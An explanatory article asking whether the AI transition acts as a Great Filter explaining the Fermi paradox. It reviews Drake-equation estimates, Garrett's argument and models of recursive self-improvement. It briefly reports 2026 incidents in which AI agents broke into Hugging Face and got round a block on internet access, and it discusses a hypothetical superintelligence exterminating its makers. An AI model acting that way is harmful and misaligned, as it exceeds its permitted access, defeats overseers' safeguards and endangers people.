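# Does advanced AI decide the fate of technological civilisations?

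## The silent sky and what the hypothesis claims

The idea that advanced AI decides the fate of technological civilisations is one proposed answer to a puzzle in astronomy. The Galaxy is old and contains many planets, yet sixty years of searching have found no sign of technology beyond Earth. A technological civilisation is any society whose technology an observer at another star could in principle detect. Advanced AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work its makers can, or more, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Some astronomers and futurists hold that any technological civilisation soon enters an AI transition, the period in which it builds advanced AI and hands most of its thinking and industry over to it. In their view, this transition determines whether the civilisation dies out, spreads through space or disappears from view, and the lack of detections is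 a clue to which outcome is usual.

### Fermi's question

The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "But where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, most probably in the summer of 1950. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* collects the memories of the three colleagues at the table. Edward Teller thought that little came of the remark. Herbert York remembered Fermi going through the chances of Earth-like planets, of life on them, of humans evolving once there was life, and of high technology lasting, then concluding that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over. York also faintly remembered Fermi giving three possible explanations for their absence: interstellar flight is impossible, everyone judges it not worth the effort, or technological civilisations die out too soon. York told Jones to discount this last memory, so it is weak evidence of what Fermi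 said, but all three explanations are still under consideration.

In 1975 Michael Hart argued that an advanced civilisation could travel between stars and would fill the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time next to the Galaxy's age. Because the Solar System holds no settlers and no remains of their engineering, he concluded that there are no extraterrestrials. The argument depends little on the exact speed of migration. *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (Annis, 1999) allows for long stops between journeys and still puts the crossing at about 100 million years, one hundredth of the Galaxy's age. Many planets have also had more time than Earth to produce a civilisation. *Astrobiological Phase Transition* (Ćirković and Vukotić, 2008) cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion.

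The silent sky is a paradox only to someone who believes that civilisations arise often, that interstellar travel is feasible, and that at least one civilisation would travel between stars and leave traces. Every answer to Fermi's question rejects at least one of these beliefs.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gave the puzzle a more general form. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an "explosion" of colonisation that spreads at close to the speed of light. As far as anyone can tell, nothing has completed this path anywhere in Earth's past light cone (every place and time from which light could have reached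 us by now). At least one step must therefore be far harder than it looks. Hanson calls the step or steps that make completing the path so unlikely the Great Filter.

The filter has to be enormous, because the region in question holds about a billion trillion stars. Hanson guesses that most of it lies in the past, in hard steps, which are evolutionary steps so improbable that on most planets they never happen in the time available. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* traces the concept of the filter to earlier work on such steps. Hanson counted roughly nine hard steps, added the need for the right kind of planet and the need to avoid self-destruction, and found that the eleven together would suffice if each let through, on average, one case in a hundred, or one in 10²² overall.

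A late filter is a Great Filter step that lies ahead of a civilisation at humanity's present stage. The idea that AI might be one is about as old as the concept. In September 1996 a contributor to a futurists' mailing list wondered whether the filter lies ahead, and whether everything depends on AIs being benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that a filter in the future would leave humanity about one chance in 10²⁰ of ever starting a wave of colonisation. A late filter acting alone would have to be that severe. Hanson later wrote that even if only one world in a million at our stage escaped nuclear war or ecological ruin, most of the filter would remain unexplained. The same would be true if only one in a million escaped destruction by AI.

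### The Drake equation

About a decade after Fermi's lunch the astronomer Frank Drake put reasoning of the kind York remembered into a formula. It gives N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that communicate by radio at a given time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett works through the terms as follows in a paper on AI and the silent sky, *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024):

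- R* is the average rate at which the Galaxy forms stars.
- fp is the fraction of stars with planets.
- ne is the mean number of planets per system with an environment favourable to life.
- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life does develop.
- fi is the fraction of inhabited planets on which intelligence arises.
- fc is the fraction of those on which an advanced technical civilisation appears.
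- L is the number of years for which such a civilisation communicates by radio.

Astronomers know the first three factors fairly well, and their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are guesswork. Astronomers often put their product at 0.1, while biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. With the optimistic value, N is about 0.01 × L, so if civilisations broadcast for 100,000 years, there would be about a thousand of them at any moment. Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, say the equation typically gives a large number of communicating civilisations, and they also call such calculations optimistic. Garrett uses the equation to argue that AI keeps L very short.

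L covers only the time during which a civilisation transmits, so one that abandons radio for something better drops out of the count just as a dead one does. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) considers the possibility that technological acceleration shortens the period in which anyone could detect a civilisation. Hanson noticed that the equation contains a probability of reaching the next stage for each stage before humanity's, but for humanity's stage it contains only a time until disappearance, with no return afterwards. It also has no term for settling other stars. A short L can therefore explain why radio telescopes have detected no signals, but explaining the absence of settlers requires the much stronger assumption that almost no civilisation ever spread to other stars.

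### What an observer could notice

A technosignature is any sign of technology that an observer can detect from a distance. Garrett lists narrowband radio transmissions, laser pulses, huge structures that pass in front of a star, and waste heat, the infrared radiation that any large user of energy must give off. Probes or the remains of mining in the Solar System would also count. Waste heat is harder to hide than radio or laser signals because a civilisation that uses a lot of energy emits it even without trying to make contact.

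The usual measure of a civilisation's energy use is the scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its planetary system, and a Type III civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its galaxy. The scale measures only energy use, so a society could possess superintelligence and still rank below Type I. Wong and Bartlett distrust what they see as the scale's underlying assumption, that past growth will continue.

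A loud civilisation is one that expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies. A quiet civilisation lacks at least one of those properties. The empty sky is direct evidence against loud civilisations within range, but much weaker evidence about quiet ones.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis about AI combines four claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. Universality: most technological civilisations build advanced AI.
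2. Timing: they do so before they have spread beyond their home planet.
3. Decisiveness: what happens in the AI transition fixes a civilisation's long-term fate.
4. Explanation: the mix of fates that civilisations meet is the reason we see nobody.

Garrett's argument depends on all four claims, though a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest. He assumes that other civilisations arise and that AI, then superintelligence, emerges early in their technical development. He argues that AI advances faster than the settlement of other planets because AI is largely a computational problem, whereas space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. He also claims that AI brings down almost all civilisations and that the silent sky is consistent with this.

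Take universality. Nearly everyone might build advanced AI, but only after settling several planets, and might then use it as one more tool while other forces shape the future. The sky could be empty simply because civilisations are rare. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, comes close to this combination. He expects machines and AIs to supplement a shrinking population inevitably, yet in his account contraception and falling birth rates decide the outcome, and the machines stop working once their makers are gone. (He also infers from the empty sky that machines will never become conscious, which is a great deal to rest on one observation.)

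The timing claim could be true by itself if only a few civilisations ever built advanced AI, and all of them did so while still confined to one planet. They might remain free to change course for millions of years afterwards, and the sky would be silent because there were so few of them.

A step could be decisive even if few civilisations reach it, or if they reach it only after settling other worlds. The claim also depends on which step is meant. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) places the decisive threshold later than advanced AI itself, at the point where AI can run, repair and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help from its makers. Past that point, he argues, some expansion becomes so easy and useful that not every civilisation would refuse it. Since nobody has found the probes that should result, he concludes that no old,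 stable civilisation within reach of the Solar System got that far.

Finally, the explanatory claim could hold without AI. Wong and Bartlett argue that civilisations grow at an accelerating rate, so each crisis leaves them less time than the last to find a solution. On their account, almost all civilisations then collapse or deliberately settle for minimal growth, and either way they stay out of sight. A published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, objects that this underestimates the chances of continued growth. Anyone who attributes the silence to AI must also defend universality and decisiveness, and, for the version in which AI destroys its makers, timing. Timing matters because a civilisation might launch self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on, before its AI destroys it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating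 Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that any filter that comes after such probes is irrelevant to Fermi's question, since the probes carry on.

The explanatory claim also has the strictest numerical requirements. Suppose a thousand civilisations within view have gone through an AI transition, and each independently had a one per cent chance of becoming loud enough for us to notice. We should then expect to see ten, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 23,000. If there were only ten civilisations, the chance of seeing none would be 90 per cent. So the more common civilisations are, the closer to zero the loud share must be to explain a silent sky. Ćirković and Vukotić raise this objection to the older theory of nuclear self-destruction, which would require cultural and social conditions, as well as physical and biological ones, to be very similar on many separate planets.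 An AI version would need to explain why outcomes are so similar.

### The possible fates

Five outcomes recur in the literature.

| Fate | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | The civilisation dies out or loses its technology for good | Whether its machines survive it |
| Lock-in | Its values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time, and nobody inside can change them | Where it lives and how visible it is |
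| Digital life at home | AI systems or copied minds live in computers around the home star | How much energy they use |
| Undetectable survival | The civilisation lasts, but human instruments cannot pick it up | Whether it stays at home |
| Expansion | The civilisation or its machines settle other stars | Who does the settling, and how visibly |

These labels describe different things (survival, freedom to change, location, visibility), so several can fit the same civilisation.

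The silence is hardest to explain if machines survive the collapse of the civilisation that built them. Garrett describes a superintelligence that eliminates its biological makers. He also writes that a postbiological civilisation, one in which machines do most of the thinking, would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. If machines routinely outlived their makers, we should be able to see them. His explanation for the silence therefore works only if the catastrophe destroys both, and he does describe such catastrophes, giving global nuclear war as an example.

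A civilisation may be locked in, expanding and invisible at once. Hanson imagined a first civilisation with a strong and stable central government that places a very high value on the natural appearance of the universe. It spreads quickly and enforces this preference on all latecomers. Hanson concedes that this scenario requires faster-than-light travel. Without such travel, the vast majority of civilisations would each have to develop the same preference for conservation.

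Digital life need not stay small either. When a member of the 1996 mailing list suggested that simulated worlds might satisfy the urge to expand, Hanson (1996) replied in *The Great Filter* that even people absorbed in virtual reality will want more and more hardware to run on, and that one dissenter is probably enough to start an expansion. If he is right, a digital civilisation stays at home for good only if lock-in leaves nobody free to dissent.

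Expansion can be hard to see. Ivliev expects small, slow, long-lived machines that preserve knowledge and biological information and use little energy by galactic standards. He contrasts this with Sergey Popov's 2026 argument that rational AI might find large-scale expansion unattractive if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. Both writers assume a rational AI but reach opposite answers on whether it would leave home, so assuming rationality does not settle the question.

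### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Some accounts liken the AI transition to a phase transition, a term with two older uses. In physics, it describes changes such as water turning to ice when the temperature falls below a threshold. This sense doesn't imply that the change is permanent, since ice can melt again. Annis generalised the idea to cases where a suppressive force falls below some threshold and a previously impossible process becomes possible.

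Annis applied the idea to the whole Galaxy, with gamma-ray bursts as the suppressive force. These flashes of high-energy radiation last seconds and release energy comparable to a supernova's. Annis assumed, but did not claim to have shown, that each burst wipes out most land life throughout a galaxy. He derived an average of one burst per galaxy every 3 million years from about 300 observed bursts a year among roughly a billion galaxies. He then modelled the rate as falling exponentially, with a decay time of 2.5 billion years, which puts the present interval at about 220 million years. He estimated that evolution on land needs some 200 million years to produce intelligence, half for sufficiently complex animals to evolve and half for intelligence to develop among them. In this model, bursts came too often for intelligence to evolve during most of the Galaxy's history, but the interval is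 now long enough for intelligent life to arise in many places at once. Annis's explanation for why nobody has visited Earth is that no civilisation has had time to do so.

The match depends heavily on the decay time. Ćirković and Vukotić use 5 billion years, and putting that value into Annis's formula, with his other figures unchanged, cuts the present interval to roughly 20 million years, far too short for intelligence to arise by his own reckoning. Their own model does not depend on the match in the same way. They simulated a billion stars, randomly assigned each planet a time to produce intelligence of between 100 million and 100 billion years, and let every catastrophe reset a planet's progress with probability Q. As Q rose, fewer planets older than Earth had intelligent life, and almost none of the much older ones did.

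Researchers still dispute how deadly the bursts are. Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledge a 2008 study that found much smaller lethal zones than earlier work, and they treat bursts as a stand-in for any catastrophe on a galactic scale. Their model can be tested because it predicts abundant simple life, a falling risk of extinction over Earth's history, and no trace in the Galaxy of a society much older than ours. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) have since extended the hard-steps model to include catastrophes that undo evolutionary progress, and found that the critical steps can then come quickly or in clusters.

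In the hypothesis about AI, the phrase refers to a rapid change inside a single civilisation that follows a threshold and is hard to reverse. Each civilisation would go through its AI transition alone and at its own date, whereas a lethal burst would strike a galaxy's planets from outside at nearly the same time on a cosmic scale. Both kinds of change could occur, but that would weaken the AI explanation of the silence, because if Annis is right, the other civilisations are too young to have reached Earth, whatever AI does to them.

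## Whether advanced AI is a normal stage of technological development

AI can explain why we have not detected other technological civilisations only if almost all of them build it. In Garrett's version, they must also do so before settling other planets. Humanity is the only known example, and it has not finished its own AI transition. The claim that almost all civilisations build AI therefore relies on general arguments about what any technological species would do, which evidence from Earth can only partly test.

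### The Intelligence Principle

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) gave the general argument its best-known form in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. His Intelligence Principle holds that the drive to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues that better knowledge gives a society an advantage over its rivals, much as bigger brains helped *Homo sapiens* to displace other hominids, and that a society that could raise its intelligence but chose not to would endanger itself. Genetic engineering is one way to raise intelligence, but the structure of the brain limits how far it can go, so he expects AI to dominate.

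Dick's principle does not require a species to value intelligence for its own sake. Faster calculation helps anyone who navigates, plans harvests, designs bridges or fights wars, so each improvement can be worth making long before anybody sets out to build a mind. This makes the principle more plausible than it first looks. It does require some pressure to keep improving, which for Dick is mostly competition. He also admits that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution and that nobody can predict even humanity's own culture, so he extrapolates from current trends.

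Dick's second argument is that civilisations may have had billions of years to become postbiological. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, the first intelligent species could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our Galaxy four to five billion years ago. Culture changes far faster than species evolve. Dick expects a civilisation to remain biological for its first century or so of electronic technology, to mix biology with machines for up to a thousand years, and after that almost certainly to be postbiological. He compares a biological phase of a few thousand years with a machine phase of billions, and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

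Dick lists the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak among those who had raised the idea before him. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio make much the same case in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains but not of electronic computers. In their view, machines may overtake humans within one or two more centuries and then persist for billions of years, so anyone who detected another civilisation would be unlikely to catch it during its short biological phase.

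This argument is a good guide to what an observer would find, but it is weak evidence that all civilisations make the transition to machines. Suppose that a thousand civilisations each spend a thousand years in biological form, and that only one leaves machines behind, which last a billion years. That adds up to a million years of biological civilisation and a billion years of machine civilisation. An observer who arrived at a random point in all those years would almost always find machines, even though 999 of the civilisations never made the transition. The argument also assumes that the machines last. If they typically survived for only ten thousand years, about one civilisation in eleven would be biological at any moment, even if all of them built AI.

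### Evidence from a single planet

Several writers have argued that AI is within any engineer's reach, because blind natural selection produced human intelligence and designers who know what they want should be able to do the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a gap in this reasoning by comparing two possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that looks back at its own history will find that evolution produced intelligence, so our existence can't by itself show that intelligence evolves easily.

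How much this objection matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Your chance of being in the first ten rooms is then 1 after heads and 1/100 after tails, so you should believe heads with probability 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses in which more people exist, which here favours tails by a factor of a hundred. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

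The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Many people are suspicious of so strong a conclusion from so little observation. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, with evolved intelligent beings as the group to sample from, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The evidence has to come from traits that observers' ancestors did not need to have.

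Complex mental abilities have evolved more than once on Earth. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities separately. This rules out some ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but the ancestor shared by octopuses and humans already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth. Human-level intelligence has also appeared only once, though Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to reach it may have prevented others from doing so.

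Even if intelligence evolves easily, civilisations are unlikely to build AI by simulating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the most powerful supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. The shortcut that has worked on Earth has been to train large networks on a vast amount of human writing. A species that kept few durable records might have to find a different one.

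The selection effect doesn't apply to progress towards AI on Earth, because human observers would exist whether or not AI was feasible. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this kind of evidence with echolocation. Someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of comparable planets, and then finds it on Earth, should consider the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first. By the same reasoning, if humanity completes its AI transition, that will suggest that such transitions are common, but it won't show that nearly every civilisation completes one. Humanity's success would be a hundred times as likely if all civilisations complete the transition as it would be if one in a hundred does, but only twice as likely as it would be if half do.

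A technological species might fail to build advanced AI for several reasons. It might lack the materials. Intelligent animals in an ocean under ice would have trouble making fire and working metal, and even more trouble making computer chips. A species with a small or stagnant economy could understand the principles of AI but be unable to afford the hardware. A species united under one government would have no rivals to punish it for holding back, which removes the main support for the Intelligence Principle. Some species might not want AI. Dick recounts that in 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway wrote that a society could avoid domination by intelligent machines only if it kept them well below its own level and regularly destroyed them or wiped their memories. Dick thinks moral objections to AI will lose their force over time. He may be right, but he is applying a prediction about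 human culture to species whose cultures are unknown.

### Whether the change would be abrupt

People who expect the AI transition to resemble a phase transition usually cite feedback, in which better AI can speed up the research that produces the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". In recent models of this feedback, an explosion is not guaranteed, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

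Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level falls. With the number of researchers and the amount of hardware held fixed, the simplest version of the model is

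dA/dt = c × A^E

where c is a constant and E is the total elasticity of new discoveries with respect to A. Two effects add up to E. Past discoveries make further ones easier or harder for everyone, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find the next improvement. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take for three constant values of E, if the first doubling takes a year.

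| Doubling of A | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 1.4 years | 1 year | 8.5 months |
| Third | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Fifth | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Tenth | 23 years | 1 year | 16 days |
| All ten together | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

If E is below one, progress keeps slowing but never stops, while if E is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. At E = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. No real system could do that, so an actual loop would have to weaken eventually. Cunningham and colleagues call growth that speeds up without extra people or hardware a self-sustaining acceleration, and they reserve "intelligence explosion" for infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

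Feedback can also run through the wider economy, because more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include both kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other research makes the growth rate infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

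A related model separates speed from feedback. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above one and shrink if it is below one. Extra money or staff can make AI advance quickly without changing R, so fast progress does not prove that the process is self-amplifying. R can also pass one before anyone notices a change in pace.

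A loop of this kind can also stop accelerating. In one of Burtsev's examples, capability runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and σ equals 2 divided by the distance left to the limit. If χ × a stays at 5, R is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 when capability reaches 0.5, and 0.5 when it reaches 0.8. The acceleration ends at 0.6, where R equals 1, unless somebody finds a new approach that raises the limit. An AI transition could therefore begin abruptly and then slow down before it produced superintelligence.

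Laboratories that share ideas can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's reproduction number is 0.7 by itself, but the pair's is 1.1.

### The pace of AI on Earth

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks progress by a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026 METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so the best-known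 curve of AI progress cannot reliably show whether the pace changes beyond that point.

The AI companies' own research is a more direct test of the feedback. In a report of 18 November 2026, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its AI agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

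The agents' performance also remains uneven. They monitored training runs without help 79 per cent of the time but succeeded at only 25 per cent of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Researchers on the first stage of training said people had come up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the report, in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others complained that the agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close checking.

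METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training hardware did not explain it. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

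Outsiders can't check much of this. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company redacted the evidence METR considered most useful. Even if the finding is correct, it leaves the main question open, because a loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. Each gain leads to another, smaller one.

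Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the threshold AI research is on. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so they estimate that the return on research effort is about one. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

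The actual figure comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still too small to establish. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. That is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

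The margin disappears if algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, a recent estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list among others. Using that figure in their formula instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. On the other hand, a wider survey of technical workers found that AI had made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a twofold gain over the same 16 points is just over 4 per cent a point. However, the 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each new point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

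Other researchers expect the loop to stay weak. Better algorithms may need ever larger computers to deliver their full benefit, in which case automated research would stall whenever the hardware supply did. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring increasing waste and repetition, making progress closer to linear than exponential. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of experiments on self-improving systems, concludes that these systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at finding new ones, but that nobody has shown them to accelerate reliably.

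The speed of the transition matters a great deal to people living through it, who would have far less time to correct mistakes in the fast case. It matters less for explaining why we see no signs of other civilisations. Even in the slowest column of the table, ten doublings take 75 years, which is very short compared with the billions of years by which planets differ in age.

### AI compared with the settlement of space

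The timing claim depends on whether a civilisation develops advanced AI before it establishes a settlement that could survive the loss of its home planet. Garrett thinks AI could surpass human abilities within a few decades, while a self-sustaining human presence on several planets may take many decades or possibly centuries. The recent record supports him. In three years, the tasks AI can complete grew from a few minutes long to many hours long, while every crew in space still depends on supplies launched from Earth.

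That order may partly reflect human history. People walked on the Moon in 1969, decades before the current progress in AI, and then stopped going. A species with a habitable neighbouring world, weaker gravity or a stronger taste for exploration might have continued. Garrett expects every technical civilisation to follow the same order as humanity because computation faces fewer physical obstacles than space travel. That reasoning should apply widely, but it shows only that AI is likely to come first, not that it nearly always does. He also expects AI to be a key tool for settling space, so any civilisation that survives the transition to advanced AI could settle space soon afterwards.

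AI companies are now planning to put computers in orbit, and Ivliev describes the largest of these plans. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory called Terafab, with a target of one terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about 80 per cent of it for use in orbit. In June, before applying to launch up to a million satellites, SpaceX presented the design, which would orbit at 600 kilometres and use an average of about 120 kilowatts for computing. Its roadmap calls for one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 and about one terawatt a year several years later. Eventually, the solar panels and radiators would be made on the Moon. Google, Amazon and Blue Origin have similar projects.

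Ivliev calls these targets commercial ambitions. One gigawatt would take about 8,300 such satellites and one terawatt about 8.3 million, so a single year's output at the later rate would fill the proposed constellation eight times over. The satellites would also rely on Earth for chips, launches and replacements, and would soon fail if those stopped, so they would not give anyone a refuge. They do suggest that a civilisation's AI may move into space before its people do, and for commercial reasons. If the Moon factories were ever built and could run without help, the makers might still be confined to one planet while their machines were not. The timing claim would then hold only for the makers.

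### Whether a civilisation can wait

A civilisation could also reverse the usual order by postponing AI, though by Garrett's estimate the delay would have to last at least decades, and perhaps centuries. The events of 2026 are a first, very small test of whether such a delay is possible.

According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Later that month OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent in training got round a block on internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI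 had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, less than two months after announcing the broader pause. Infobae also reports that the average OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62 per cent between September and October.

These pauses show that companies will stop briefly when something goes wrong and the cost is tolerable. They are very weak evidence about a century-long delay, which would last about 2,600 times as long as the August pause. They were also voluntary, covered a few companies and followed specific accidents. Public resistance may last longer. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But Garrett expects some countries to bend any international rules to gain an advantage,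 and Dick's principle relies on that same competition.

Even if humanity fails to delay advanced AI, other civilisations might succeed. A species with a single government and longer lives might find a pause of several centuries ordinary. Keeping one up for ever is much harder. Suppose a civilisation bans advanced AI, and each century brings a one-in-ten chance that somebody breaks the ban. The ban then has a 73 per cent chance of lasting three centuries, possibly long enough to settle another planet, but only about one chance in 38,000 of lasting ten thousand years. At that rate, almost every civilisation that survived would eventually build advanced AI, but many would do so after they had spread beyond their home planet. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that nearly all surviving civilisations reach this stage than a claim about when they reach it.

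## The view that AI ends most technological civilisations

Suppose that nearly every technological civilisation builds advanced AI while it still lives on one planet. This would explain why we have not detected any others only if the AI transition almost always ended in disaster and the disaster left nothing detectable behind. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, raised this possibility for readers in the intelligence services. The following year, Garrett used it to estimate how long civilisations last.

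### War, then superintelligence

Garrett describes a danger that comes before superintelligence. Rival groups on the same planet build AI into their weapons and military decision-making to outdo one another. These systems react faster than people can, so a conflict may grow far beyond what anybody intended. His worst-case example is a global thermonuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. In a shorter account for The Conversation, he adds that people already willingly hand over power to systems that work faster than they do, and that governments hesitate to regulate military AI because it gives them a strategic advantage.

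A civilisation that avoids such a war must still deal with superintelligence. Garrett accepts that ordinary AI may need its makers to exist, but he finds it hard to imagine that superintelligence would. Living beings use a lot of energy and space, and a system devoted to efficient computation might treat them as a nuisance. It could get rid of them quickly, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett also doubts that people could stay useful by merging with machines through brain implants, because bodies need complicated upkeep, wear out fast and process information slowly.

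Garrett thinks a civilisation could escape this fate by settling several planets before any of this happens. It could then lose one planet to AI and learn from the loss, or test advanced AI on an isolated planet first. But he expects AI to arrive too early for that, and regulation to lag behind it. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) doubts that distance would help, because a superintelligence could reach a colony before the colonists did. If so, a second planet would offer little protection, but an AI able to reach it could also spread through space.

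Garrett gives no probability for either the war or the takeover. He infers from the unprecedented speed of technological change on Earth that all technical civilisations will probably misjudge how much AI will change them. An objection on Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, is that this "probable" is based entirely on human experience. The objection is fair, because competition between states and overconfidence are human failings, and another species could have less of either.

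### A lifetime of 100 to 200 years

Garrett estimates that a civilisation communicates by radio for a period, L, of about 100 to 200 years. His version of the Drake equation, N ≈ 0.01 × L, then gives only one or two such civilisations in the Galaxy at any time.

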